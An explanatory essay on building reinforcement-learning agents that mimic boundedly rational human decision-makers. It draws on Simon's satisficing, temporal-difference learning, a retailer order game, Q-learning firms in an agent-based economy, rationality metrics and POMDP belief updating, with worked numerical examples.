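# Modelling bounded rationality in reinforcement-learning agents that stand in for people

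## Bounded rationality and the parts of a learning agent

Bounded rationality is decision-making under limits of information, memory, attention, time or computing power. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Researchers who simulate markets, epidemics or organisations need simulated people, and some now train them by reinforcement learning. These agents should behave as people would, mistakes included, but standard training methods push them towards the best behaviour they can reach, and people often fall short of that.

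A supplier has 90 units of a good, and two retailers can each sell 50. Each retailer may order up to 100 units. If the orders exceed the stock, the supplier divides it in proportion to them, so a retailer who orders more gets more. According to game theory, each should order 100. Chen, Su and Zhao (2012), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Capacity Allocation Games with the Quantal Response Equilibrium*, put paid volunteers in the retailers' place and found that they inflated their orders much less than the theory predicts. Evans and Ganesh (2024), in *Learning and Calibrating Heterogeneous Bounded Rational Market Behaviour with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, report that the volunteers were 30 university students, paired at random over 30 rounds, and that their most common orders were between 60 and 80.

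### Choosing what is good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon set out to replace the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows his options, has stable preferences and can calculate which option ranks highest. Simon wanted a chooser with the information and computing capacity that organisms have. He wrote that some of the constraints on choice lie "within the skin" of the organism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he introduced the term "bounded rationality" two years later.

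*Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon's Nobel lecture (1978), traces the idea of bounded rationality to his study of playgrounds in Milwaukee in 1934–5. The school board and the public works department ran the playgrounds together and seemed to agree on their purpose, but quarrelled constantly over how to divide money between maintenance and play supervision. According to his economics books, they should have balanced the marginal returns of the two activities. They couldn't, because nobody had a measurable relation between spending and results. Simon sorted such failures into three kinds: people do not know all their alternatives, they are uncertain about outside events, and they cannot calculate the consequences of their actions.

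People can search until they find something good enough, which Simon called satisficing. In his example, a man selling a house has an aspiration level of $15,000, the price he regards as acceptable, and takes the first offer that reaches it. Treating $16,000 and $25,000 as equally acceptable can be rational because offers may come one at a time, and he may have to accept or refuse each before he sees the next. The aspiration level can also change, rising when good options are easy to find and falling when they are scarce.

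An optimal seller sets each day's acceptance price equal to the price he can expect if he refuses that day's offers and sets all his later acceptance prices optimally. This requires nearly complete knowledge of the probabilities of future offers. The satisficing seller has a much easier task, because he starts with a high acceptance price and adjusts it in response to the offers he receives. Simon used chess to get a rough measure of how much search satisficing saves. He estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle game allows about 10²⁴ legal variations, but by looking only for a clearly good move, he could settle each of two test positions after examining fewer than 100.

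Many economists have read bounded rationality, including satisficing, as optimisation that takes the cost of searching into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this reading with Milton Friedman's "as if" method, on which a model may describe people as if they solved an optimisation problem without supposing that they do. Simon had himself shown that search can be written as utility maximisation, but he objected that a person would then have to estimate the costs and returns of further search in a situation already too complicated for optimisation. The dispute matters here because many learning agents are built on the economists' reading. Evans and Ganesh, for instance, treat their agents as constrained optimisers and deliberately leave aside the psychological causes of the constraint. If such agents choose as people do, that is evidence about people's choices but much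 weaker evidence about the thinking behind them.

### Four limits

It helps to separate four limits that people often group together as "imperfect rationality". The first is what a person can see. A retailer, for example, knows her own demand but not the order her rival is about to place. The second is what she hears from others, such as a remark from the supplier's driver about how the rival is stocking up, which may reach her late or not at all. The third is what she can process, since even with all the facts she may not follow the consequences very far. The fourth is how reliably she picks the best option after comparing them, since she may know that ordering 90 is better than ordering 70 and still order 70.

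The same order can come from any of these limits. A retailer who asks for 70 may be guessing at a rival whose needs she cannot see. She may have heard that the rival will order 56, in which case 70 is exactly right, because 90 × 70/126 gives her the 50 units she can sell. She may have stopped calculating early, or she may have slipped. A modeller cannot tell from a single order which explanation is correct, and one who builds in the wrong limit may match the data but predict badly when conditions change. Better information would change the retailer's orders if the rumour caused them, but it might not if she tends to slip.

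### The reinforcement-learning loop

A drive home from work contains every part of the loop. At each step the world is in some state, which covers everything relevant to the trip, such as the traffic on each road, the weather, and the slow truck around the next bend. The driver receives an observation, the part of the state that reaches her. She takes an action, such as choosing the highway or the back road, and gets a reward, a single number that stands for what she wants. Here the reward is minus the number of minutes the last stretch took. Her action helps determine the next state, and the loop starts again.

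Her policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each situation s. It might put 90% on the highway and 10% on the back road on a dry evening. Where she sees only part of the state, a condition called partial observability, her observation takes the place of s. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, the discounted total of all rewards to come:

π* = argmax over π of E_π [ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

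E_π is the average over all chance outcomes when the agent follows π. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away has about 35% of the weight of an immediate one, and at γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters. For the drive, γ = 1 is suitable because a minute lost near home counts as much as a minute lost near the office. Evans and Ganesh keep this exponential form but note that hyperbolic discounting, which drops steeply at first and then flattens, might fit human decisions better. An agent trained only to maximise this expected discounted reward, and not to imitate people, is an optimal controller.

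To improve a policy, many algorithms estimate values. The value V(s) of a state is the return the agent can expect from there onwards under its current policy, and Q(s,a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a. Temporal-difference learning corrects these estimates one step at a time:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α [ rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) ]

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between the old estimate and a new one that includes the reward just received. The learning rate α sets how much of the gap the agent closes.

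The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives numbers for such a drive. The driver leaves the highway after 20 minutes and expects the rest of the trip to take another 15, so V = −15. Ten minutes later she is stuck behind a truck on a narrow road and expects 10 more. The prediction error is −10 + (−10) − (−15) = −5. With α = ½, the value of "leaving the highway" moves from −15 to −17.5, so next time she will expect 17.5 minutes from that point. She learns this while still behind the truck. If she had waited until she got home, the rest of the trip would have taken 23 minutes, giving an error of −8, and the same α would have moved the value to −19. Perhaps neither change is wise, because the truck may have been bad luck. A smaller α would make both changes smaller.

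Some evidence supports the loop as an account of human learning too. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, dopamine neurons fire in a pattern that resembles the prediction error, and simple updates of this kind capture many aspects of human and animal learning. But standard algorithms often fail to capture its full range, according to the same entry. People also hold rules in working memory and recall particular past episodes. A flexible learning model can fit the effects of such memory, so these effects can be mistaken for reinforcement learning. The loop is therefore a reasonable frame for a stand-in agent but an incomplete account of human psychology.

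### Nash equilibrium

A retailer cannot treat her rival as part of the environment, as a driver can treat other cars, because the rival's best order depends on her own. In the game as Evans and Ganesh set it up, each unit sold brings a profit of 5 and each unit left over costs 2. If both retailers order 50, each receives 45 units and earns 225. A retailer who foresees this does better to order 63, which brings her just over 50 units and a profit of nearly 250. The rival's best reply to 63 is 79, the reply to 79 is 99, and the reply to 99 is the limit of 100. Orders stop rising there, and against an order of 100, any smaller order brings fewer than 45 units.

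A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own. Here it is 100 for both retailers, and each gets 45 units and earns 225, the same as if both had chosen 50. *Nash equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions explained by Q-learning with intrinsic costs* notes that a lone decision-maker in a fixed environment can find the best action in a single sweep, whereas an equilibrium is a fixed point of everyone's adjustments to everyone else. An equilibrium can also be a random mix of actions, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each player chooses the three actions with equal probability.

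Game theorists need such a benchmark because the best order is undefined without an assumption about what the rival will do. The equilibrium determines both orders at once from the rules of the game alone. Simon granted that perfect rationality is attractive because it lets theorists predict behaviour "without stirring out of our armchairs". It also provides a fixed reference point for measuring how far people stray.

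Against people, however, a different order can earn more than the equilibrium order. If a rival orders 70, the most profitable order is 88, which earns about 250, while the equilibrium order of 100 leaves nearly three units unsold and earns about 244. Chen and colleagues found that their retailers became more rational as they repeated the game, which gives some support to the defence that people will learn to play the equilibrium with practice. But they concluded that play may never converge on it.

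### Agent-based models and their hand-written rules

Agent-based models instead simulate the actions of many individual agents, which together produce a social outcome such as a price or the course of an epidemic. They need no equilibrium, and they are attractive because the agents can differ from one another and can be less than perfectly rational. But the modeller usually writes the rules for each agent's behaviour by hand. Evans and Ganesh report that this has drawn persistent criticism, notably from economists, because the results depend on the modeller's judgement about the rules.

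The retailer game is an example of this problem. A modeller could reproduce the students' most common orders with the rule "order between 20% and 60% more than you can sell". But if the supplier's stock rises from 90 to 120, enough for both retailers, the rule still inflates their orders. Two retailers who each ask for 70 units receive 60 and have ten left unsold, and no person would keep doing that for long. The same objection applies to satisficing, since somebody has to choose the $15,000 and how fast it changes.

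Learning agents can avoid this problem. The modeller specifies an agent's goals and possible actions, and training produces the rule. If the stock changes, the agent can train again. The method also suits people who already have a simulation. Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that reinforcement learning needs only sampled steps from a simulator, while classical dynamic programming needs the reward function and the probabilities of every transition. He also warns that the algorithms are brittle and can settle on a poor policy without any sign of it. A badly trained agent may therefore seem to make human mistakes when the software is at fault.

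Good training creates a different difficulty because the agent then tends towards the equilibrium order of 100. To get a stand-in for a person, the modeller has to build the four limits into the loop deliberately, each in its own place. Limits on what a person can see act between the state and the observation, so the driver sees the rain on her windscreen but not the truck round the bend. What she hears from others is also part of the observation, but it comes through other agents, so it depends on who passes on a traffic warning and when. Limits on processing act between the observation and the policy. They restrict how finely her action probabilities can respond to what she has observed, or how far they can move from habit. Rational inattention, the theory that people weigh the value of information against the effort of attending to it, belongs here. Unreliable choice acts between her estimates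 of how good each action is and the action she takes. Under softmax choice, for example, better actions are more likely but worse ones still occur.

All four also affect what the agent learns, because its updates use only the observations it received and the actions it took. A driver who never hears the traffic warnings will average the jammed and clear evenings into a single value for the highway, while a better-informed driver would learn a separate value for each kind of evening.

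## How modelling a person differs from training an optimal controller

### One simulator, two purposes

Suppose a taxi company wants a driverless car that gets passengers home fast, and a city's traffic planner wants to know how many drivers will take the back road when roadworks close a lane of the highway. Both can train an agent in the same simulator with the same algorithm. The company needs an optimal controller, so every minute the agent saves is a gain. The planner needs a stand-in agent, a simulated decision-maker that behaves as a person would. If her agent finds a shortcut that no real driver takes, her forecast gets worse.

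Rawat traces this difference to two research cultures. Economists mostly try to understand the world, and work back from observed choices to the preferences and constraints behind them, while engineers try to act in it and usually take the objective as given. The company can decide to subtract one point per minute. The planner has to find out what drivers care about from ambiguous evidence, since a driver who stays on a jammed highway may hate narrow roads or may not know about the jam. Economists call this the identification problem, which is whether the data are enough to tell the true model from others that would produce the same observations. Laboratory experiments make it easier, because experimenters who pay volunteers according to their profit know at least one thing the volunteers want.

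The company should also give its car every useful sensor reading, but the planner must withhold some information from her agent. Her simulator contains the speed of every vehicle, and an agent that can read all of them will avoid jams that no human driver could foresee.

A controller in training and an agent that stands in for a person both sometimes act at random, but for different reasons. A common training method, ε-greedy exploration, picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value. The random actions let the controller discover options it would otherwise not try, and the engineer usually lowers ε as training goes on. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) gives exploration as an example of behaviour that looks irrational but serves to maximise reward. In a stand-in agent, the randomness is part of the model of the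 person. If one driver in ten takes the slower road on an ordinary evening, the agent should still take it a tenth of the time after training, and the planner has to estimate that share from data.

Modelling a person and training an optimal controller are easy to confuse because the same mathematics can serve either purpose. Evans and Ganesh point out that popular algorithms penalise large changes in the policy between training steps to keep learning stable. Evans and Ganesh's own penalty has a similar form, but it measures how far an agent departs from its prior beliefs about what to do, and they include it to represent the limits of human processing.

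The company does not care how badly its car drove during its first million simulated trips, since only the final policy goes on the road. Rawat calls this position "simulator omnipotence": researchers can generate as much experience as they like at almost no cost. The planner, however, also wants to predict drivers' early trips. Drivers need time to learn the new travel times after the roadworks begin, and the first week's jams depend on how they learn. The student retailers in the experiment by Chen and colleagues also changed their orders over 30 rounds, so a model of only their last few orders would leave out most of what they did.

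A controller can be judged by the reward it earns, but a model of people has to be judged by how well it predicts what they do. In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) say such a model should predict people's choices accurately and should still do so in new situations. The 2015 Choice Prediction Competition tested accuracy. Its organisers published how often people had preferred one gamble to another in 90 pairs of gambles, and entrants had to predict the frequencies for further pairs. Psychological models tended to beat off-the-shelf machine learning, and the winning entry combined several heuristics, or rules of thumb. An agent that always took the gamble with the higher average payoff would have earned the most from the gambles, but it would have done badly in the competition because it predicts that everyone will choose the same gamble,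 when people may split 60 to 40.

A controller trained on human data is not necessarily a good stand-in for a person. In offline reinforcement learning, for instance, an algorithm learns from a fixed record of past decisions, which may well be human. But as Rawat notes, the aim is still to find a decision rule with a high value, which may be better than anything in the record.

### Why the limits must be present during training

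A modeller cannot represent a whole population by training one optimal controller and then adding noise to its policy to mimic human error, a little for skilled people and a lot for unskilled ones. Evans and Ganesh use rock-paper-scissors to explain why.

In rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, every action averages zero against an equilibrium player, who mixes the three equally. If an agent meets only such players, training does not favour any action. When it is then paired with someone who always plays scissors, the agent keeps mixing equally and still averages zero, although rock would win every round. It never learned to respond with rock because rock scored no better on average than the other actions against any opponent in training. Adding noise afterwards changes its action probabilities at random, so they would shift towards rock only by luck.

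Playing rock every time is still the best reply when the opponent's bias is much weaker. If he plays scissors half the time and rock and paper a quarter each, rock earns an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round, scissors earns nothing and paper loses 0.25. Once the agent plays rock, the opponent starts to lose and may learn to play paper instead. A simulation of people should show them adjusting to one another's mistakes, which it can do only if the agents make those mistakes while they are still learning.

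The same thing happens in the retailers' game. Two optimal controllers that train against each other learn the equilibrium order of 100, and noise added afterwards scatters their orders below it. But the noise does not make a skilled retailer settle on 88, the best reply to a rival who orders 70, so the modeller gets the experts wrong as well as the novices.

A similar problem can arise with a single agent. A walker who knows she sometimes stumbles keeps away from a cliff edge. A controller trained without stumbles will take the shortest path, which runs along the edge, and if the modeller adds stumbles after training, it will fall off far more often than a person would. Adding noise after training is reasonable only for errors people have had no chance to learn about, such as a slip of the finger in the first round of an experiment.

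The obvious remedy is to train each agent with its own limits from the start, but a large population would then need many policies. Evans and Ganesh avoid this by training one shared policy that takes each agent's degree of limitation as an input.

### Profit-maximising firms in a simulated economy

Reinforcement learning can also make simulated people more rational than the ones they replace. *Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling* (Brusatin, Padoan and colleagues, 2024) starts with an existing agent-based model of an economy with 1,000 workers, one bank, 20 firms that make machinery and 100 that make consumer goods. Each household visits a few consumer-goods firms at random, buys from the cheapest first, and moves on to the next if it has money left. Competition is stiffer when households visit more firms. Unsold goods spoil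 at the end of each period.

In the original model, these 100 firms follow a fixed rule. A firm that has sold out raises its price if it was charging less than the market average, and otherwise plans to produce more. A firm with unsold goods cuts its price if it was charging the average or more, and otherwise plans to produce less. Brusatin and colleagues call such firms boundedly rational because the rule does not come from maximising anything.

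They then replaced between one and 20 of the firms with agents trained by Q-learning. This form of temporal-difference learning corrects the action values Q(s,a) on the assumption that the agent's next action will be the best it knows of:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ the next situation and a′ an action available there. The learning rate α was 0.1 and the discount factor γ was 0.95. The reward was the firm's profit after inflation, or −100 if the firm went bankrupt. The learners received the same two signals as the other firms, rounded into bins, and chose percentage changes in price and production. They trained for 100 runs of 5,000 steps each. All their actions were random in the first run, and the random share then fell by a tenth with each run until it reached 1%. Brusatin and colleagues treated both randomness and the learning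 period as an engineer would, as means of training. They reported results from 20 further runs, in which the learners always took the action with the highest estimate.

When households visited only two or three firms, a single learner produced very little and charged extremely high prices, relying on customers who had few other sellers. Brusatin and colleagues call this the market power strategy. When households visited more firms, the learner switched abruptly to dumping, where it kept its price just below its competitors', produced a lot and took a large share of the market. It also learned to avoid bankruptcy, whereas a rule-following firm's sales sometimes fell to zero.

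A third strategy appeared when several learners competed and households visited five firms. If the learners shared one table of Q-values, one or two of them would dump, but three or more charged roughly the market price and sold moderate amounts, and profits fell sharply. Brusatin and colleagues call this strategy perfect competition, though they admit that they stretch the term. With separate tables, three learners could all keep dumping, four divided between dumping and perfect competition, and among 15 some also adopted the market power strategy. Learners with separate tables could not communicate, but by dividing into groups with different strategies they earned more on average than learners that shared a table.

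Total output was higher than in the original model for every number of learners, and it peaked with seven to 15 learners that shared a table. Dumping raised volatility, the standard deviation of output over the last 1,000 steps, by pushing rule-following firms towards bankruptcy, while perfect competition lowered it. With a shared table, volatility was therefore above its original level for one or two learners and below it for three or more. With separate tables, where some learners went on dumping, volatility was consistently higher than with a shared table and declined only gradually as learners were added. In a further test, every household suddenly became 30% more inclined to spend. An economy with seven learners met the extra demand faster than the original one and had less inflation.

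Brusatin and colleagues call the learners "fully rational", which overstates what they can do. The learners maximise profit, but they see only two rounded signals and know nothing of their rivals' plans. They have the same limits on information as the original firms but do not follow a fixed rule. The rule-following firms never change their behaviour, however often a rival undercuts them. Real owners probably would, so some of the volatility may come from mixing firms that learn with firms that cannot. The volatility also depends on whether the learners share a table, a choice that no economic theory dictates. The researchers judged the learners by their profits and did not compare their prices with those of real firms, so the results describe what a profit-seeker could do in this economy better than what a business owner would do.

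### Measuring the distance from rational action

Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose a way to put a number on an agent's departures from rationality. They call an action perfectly rational if it has the highest true value in the environment where the agent is finally used. Any other action has a loss:

loss(s,a) = Q\*(s,a°) − Q\*(s,a)

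Q\* is the true value of an action if the agent acts optimally afterwards, and a° is the perfectly rational action. If the back road would take a driver 24 minutes and the highway 30, choosing the highway has a loss of 6 minutes. R is the sum of the expected losses over a whole trip, and R̂ is the same calculation over the training episodes. Qian and colleagues call the difference between them, |R − R̂|, the rational risk gap.

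They split this gap into two parts. The extrinsic part comes from differences between the training environment and the one where the agent is used, as when a driver learned her routes before roadworks began. The intrinsic part comes from learning on a finite number of episodes, so it would remain even if the environment stayed the same. A driver who learned on ten evenings that all happened to be dry may choose badly in the rain.

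Qian and colleagues prove an upper limit for each part. The limit on the extrinsic part grows with the square of the number of steps in an episode and with the distance between the two environments. They measure this distance by how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one environment into the other. The limit on the intrinsic part depends on how flexible the agent's possible value functions are, and it includes a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of training episodes. More practice on the old roads can therefore reduce the intrinsic part, but not the extrinsic part, which comes from the roadworks.

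The word "intrinsic" could mislead someone who is modelling people, because it does not refer to mental limits such as inattention or habit. A habit that adds six minutes to each of a driver's trips, both in training and afterwards, raises R and R̂ equally and cancels out of the gap. An agent could make serious mistakes everywhere and still have a gap near zero, so for a stand-in agent the loss itself is more informative than the gap.

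A stand-in agent can match people's average loss and still make different choices from theirs, because the size of a loss does not show what someone chose or why. Qian and colleagues deliberately measure rationality objectively, so a driver who takes the highway because she could not have known about an accident still incurs a loss. Different choices can also produce the same loss. If a rival orders 70, a retailer who orders 83 and one who orders 100 both earn about 244, roughly 6 less than the best possible. The cautious retailer misses sales and the aggressive one is left with unsold stock, but they are equally far from perfect rationality.

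Qian and colleagues tested their theory on two small grid tasks, Taxi and Cliff Walking, with a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. The environment replaced a share of the agent's actions with random ones during training but not afterwards. The gap widened as that share rose from 0 to 70%, in line with the theory. They also expected a penalty on large network weights to narrow the gap, because it makes the value functions less flexible. At the best strength they tried, the penalty cut the gap from about 35 to 15 in Taxi and from about 207 to 150 in Cliff Walking. But two of the five strengths made almost no difference in Cliff Walking, so the results support the theory less strongly than the "full agreement" the researchers report. The experiments also used no human choices, so a modeller cannot use them to work out how large a person's losses should be.

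### Constrained optimisation or heuristics

A measure of this kind makes sense only if a best action exists. Researchers have long disagreed about whether bounded rationality should refer to an optimum. Some hold that people make the best use they can of limited resources, while others hold that people follow heuristics that don't optimise anything. According to Todd and Gigerenzer (2003), Simon "decried" the first view.

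Simon objected that working out whether more search is worthwhile is itself too hard for people. Collins, in *Gerd Gigerenzer's Rationality for Mortals*, reports that the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer takes this objection further, arguing that an optimiser with constraints may need more brainpower than one without them.

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, accept the objection for single decisions. They instead optimise the program that makes the decisions. A chess program that always finds the right move is useless if it takes 10⁵⁰ times too long. A bounded-optimal program plays as well as any program could on the same machine with the same time limit. Its designer does the optimising beforehand, so the program never has to work out how much computation to use on each move. They also thought Simon's satisficing was useful for describing people but gave no general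 guidance on designing an agent. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi quote a related definition by Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum, under which a rational decision has the highest expected utility after accounting for the computation it requires.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the idea to human minds. They define the best heuristic for a situation as

h\* = argmax over h in H of { E[u(result)] − E[cost of using h] }

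H is the set of heuristics that a person's brain can carry out, u is the utility of the result, and the cost term covers the time and mental effort the heuristic takes. People don't have to solve this equation in their heads, because evolution, childhood development and learning have already solved most of it. The best heuristic may be very simple. Lieder and Griffiths cite a 2011 result by Caplin and colleagues, who showed that satisficing with an adjustable aspiration level is optimal for certain problems in which getting information takes resources. Reinforcement learning is similar in that the heavy computation happens during training, and the finished policy needs little computation to run.

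Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, objects that many important decisions have no optimum to approximate. Expected utility works in a "small world", such as a roulette table, where people know every possible future state and its consequences. A company launching a new product is in a large world, where it cannot list everything that might happen and so cannot assign probabilities that add up to one. Other problems have a best answer that nobody can compute. A salesman looking for the shortest tour of 61 towns has more possible routes than there are atoms in the universe.

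Gigerenzer also argues that heuristics can do better than more elaborate methods. Take-the-best compares two options on the most informative clue that separates them and ignores the rest. Ignoring information introduces some bias, but this can be more than offset because the rule is less sensitive to chance patterns in a small data set. His group found data sets on which such heuristics predicted as well as or better than random forests and support vector machines, two standard machine-learning methods. He contrasts this with a 2014 review of 50 years of evidence, which found that utility functions had little or no power to predict choices outside the data used to fit them. That finding is a concern for anyone who builds stand-in agents by giving them a utility function.

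The success of simple heuristics is consistent with Lieder and Griffiths's account, since their formula would select a rule that predicts better with less effort. Their complaint is that psychologists have proposed so many heuristics that it is often hard to say which one people will use in a new situation. Ho and Griffiths make the same point when they describe the research on biases as a long list of things people do wrong in particular settings. Gigerenzer's group studies which environments suit which heuristics, and has shown, for instance, that no linear model can beat take-the-best if the importance of the clues falls off exponentially. Such results show where a heuristic works, but a modeller also needs to know when people will use it.

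Lieder and Griffiths have more difficulty with large worlds. They relax their definition so that a heuristic need only be the best one given what a person has learned about the environment so far. But the relaxed formula still averages over the environments the person might be in, which requires a list of those environments and their probabilities, and Gigerenzer denies that people have such a list. A modeller who can choose the costs freely could also make almost any behaviour look optimal. Lieder and Griffiths accept that researchers must measure people's actual limits independently. They present their approach as a method for producing models and don't claim that people are optimal. They cite perception experiments in which people gathered more evidence before deciding than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy required.

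A simulator is always a small world, because a programmer has written down its states and rewards. It therefore has a constrained optimum, even if the training algorithm does not find it. Whether constrained optimisation is a good model of people depends on whether they face a similarly well-defined problem. It is a reasonable starting point for retailers who play the same game for 30 rounds, but much less plausible for a household in the first week of an unfamiliar epidemic. An agent trained on thousands of simulated runs of that epidemic has experience that no household could have, and a simple heuristic may describe the household better.

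The two views also predict different responses to a change in conditions. If the retailers' supplier now has enough stock for everyone, a constrained optimiser that trains again will lower its order towards 50, while a retailer using a rule of thumb will keep over-ordering until unsold stock leads her to stop. The first few rounds after such a change should therefore be better evidence of which view is right than many rounds of settled play.

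## Limited information and random communication

### From hidden state to action

A driver has to choose between the highway and the back road before she can see whether the highway is jammed. Researchers model choices like this as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Apparently Irrational Choice as Optimal Sequential Decision Making* (Chen, Chang and Howes, 2021) defines a POMDP as a set of states S, actions A and observations O, a transition rule T, an observation rule Z, a reward rule R and a discount factor γ. The reinforcement-learning loop runs as before, but the agent cannot see the state sₜ. After its action aₜ, the world moves to a new state with probability T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ), and the agent receives an observation with probability Z(oₜ₊₁|sₜ₊₁,aₜ). The agent can base its choices only on the history hₜ of its observations and actions, so its policy is π(a|hₜ) instead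 of π(a|s).

A history gets longer with every step. The agent can condense it into a belief b(s), which is the probability it gives to each possible state, and revise the belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ Z(o|s′,a) · Σₛ T(s′|s,a) b(s)

The agent uses the sum to predict how the world may have changed since the last step. It then uses Z to give more weight to the states that make the new observation likely. The sign ∝ means the agent rescales the results to add up to 1.

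Say the highway is jammed on 20% of evenings. It takes 25 minutes when clear and 45 when jammed, which averages 29, and the back road always takes 32, so the driver plans to take the highway. Near the junction she sees brake lights ahead. She would see them on 80% of jammed evenings, but also on 30% of clear ones. Her belief in a jam rises to

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.16 / 0.40 = 40%

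The highway now takes 33 minutes on average, so she takes the back road. If she first stops ten minutes for petrol, she also needs the prediction step. Suppose that in those ten minutes a quarter of jams clear and new ones form on 5% of clear roads. Her estimate of the chance that the highway is jammed falls from 40% to 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 33%. The highway's average time drops to 31.6 minutes, so she should take the highway instead.

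On six in ten of the evenings when she sees brake lights, the highway is clear and the back road takes her seven minutes longer, even though she made the best possible use of what she saw. An agent that updates its beliefs perfectly is therefore still an optimal controller, but it has poor sensors. It becomes boundedly rational in a stronger sense when the modeller also limits its memory or its ability to compute the update. Most POMDPs are too hard to solve exactly anyway, so many agents learn a policy from a record of past observations and never compute a belief.

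A driver without a radio and a driver who has switched hers off both miss the traffic report, but handing out free radios would help only the first. A modeller should therefore remove information the agent lacks from the observation, but keep information the agent ignores and use either a policy that gives it little weight or a penalty for attending to it, which a later section covers. People do ignore information that is one click away. *Dynamic social learning in temporally and spatially variable environments* (2020) reports an experiment in which participants could open boxes that showed what other group members had chosen and how experienced they were. They opened 75–90% of the boxes with choices but only 50–65% of those with experience, and they opened more after the environment had changed or they had moved to a new region. In a fitted learning model, social information had a weight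 of only 0.29 in their decisions, so they also discounted much of what they had looked at.

### What the agent sees, how clearly and for how long

The modeller has to decide which variables the agent sees, how noisy they are and how long it remembers them. Each decision can change the simulation's outcome.

Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 900 agents on a grid, where each repeatedly played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. In this game both players do well if they cooperate, but each does better by defecting. Each agent saw only its own last action and the last action of each neighbour. Cooperation collapsed when the agents explored more during training, but it lasted longer when Weng and Lee added signals showing how far training had progressed and how much the agents were exploring. Adding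 these signals helps an engineer who wants cooperation, but it would be a mistake in a model of people, because nobody can observe how far a simulation's training has progressed.

Noise can affect different variables at different times. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* (Taylor-Davies, 2026) simulates foragers who learn which mushrooms are poisonous from features such as the colour and size of the cap. On each trial, a forager perceives only a random subset of the features, and κ sets how many it perceives on average. It may notice the spots on one mushroom and miss them on the next. This differs from colour-blindness, which would hide the same feature every time.

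Even a small change in what agents remember can affect their accuracy. In *Social Learning in a Changing World* by Frongillo, Schoenebeck and Tamuz (2017), agents track a changing quantity, such as a price, by combining a new noisy measurement each round with their neighbours' estimates from the previous round. Agents who recalculate the best weights every round but remember nothing else can all end up less accurate than agents with well-chosen fixed weights. If each agent can also remember one extra number, its revised estimate of the previous state, then a group in which everyone sees everyone else's estimates reaches the best accuracy possible with any linear rule.

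Modellers have no general theory for deciding which of these choices is right. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) lists realistic state representation among the field's open questions. The best evidence comes from studies that impose one limit on a model and compare the results with people's choices.

### Noisy calculations and preference reversals

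People torn between two options often come to favour one of them when a third, clearly worse option appears beside it. Chen, Chang and Howes take an example from a 2012 experiment by Trueblood, in which participants used two kinds of evidence to judge which of three suspects had most likely committed a crime. Two of the suspects, the target and the competitor, were equally likely culprits. The third, the decoy, was a weaker match than the target on both kinds of evidence. Participants chose the target more often than the competitor, which psychologists call the attraction effect. Psychologists also find a compromise effect, where people favour an option that lies between two others, and a similarity effect, where a decoy that closely resembles one option leads people to favour the other. All three effects look irrational, since the decoy provides no information about which of the other two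 options is better.

Chen, Chang and Howes asked whether such reversals could come from an agent that makes good use of poor information. Their agent chooses among three gambles, each with a probability and a prize, and these six numbers are the hidden state. Of the agent's twelve actions, three estimate a gamble's expected value with random error, six compare two gambles' probabilities or prizes with an occasional wrong answer, and three choose a gamble and end the task. The agent gains 1 for choosing the best gamble, loses 1 for choosing any other, and loses a small amount for each estimate or comparison. They trained it on three million samples, with gambles drawn to resemble those in an earlier human experiment. In the version fitted to Trueblood's data, the agent lost 0.1 for an estimate and 0.01 for a comparison, and one comparison in ten returned a random answer. A single policy produced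 all three effects.

Comparisons are useful because they give the agent information about gambles it has not compared. If it knows only that the first of three randomly drawn gambles is worth more than the second, the first is the best in two of the three possible orderings. Choosing a gamble that beats a decoy is therefore generally sensible. But the experimenter has made the target and the competitor equally good, so the same inference biases the agent toward the target. An agent that could both estimate and compare earned more at every noise level than one that could only estimate. The attraction effect grew when estimates became noisier, and shrank when comparisons became noisier or information cost more. That decrease is consistent with experiments in which people under time pressure showed weaker context effects.

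The match with people is suggestive but not a strong test. Both the agent and Trueblood's participants chose the decoy about 2% of the time. The human attraction effect averaged 0.17 in one experiment and 0.14 in another, but the model can produce effects from zero to more than 0.43, depending on its noise and cost settings. Chen, Chang and Howes adjusted these settings until the agent showed the human pattern, and used quite different ones for the second experiment, with the calculation noise at 0.5 instead of 4. They do not claim a better fit than other models.

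The order of the agent's steps would be harder to fit by adjusting a few settings. The agent usually began by estimating all three gambles. In the attraction task, about nine times in ten, it then compared prizes before choosing. Other researchers think people prefer comparing to calculating, and in eye-tracking studies people switch between options more often than they study one option at a time. So the agent may make humanlike choices through a different process from the one people use.

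### Poachers with short memories

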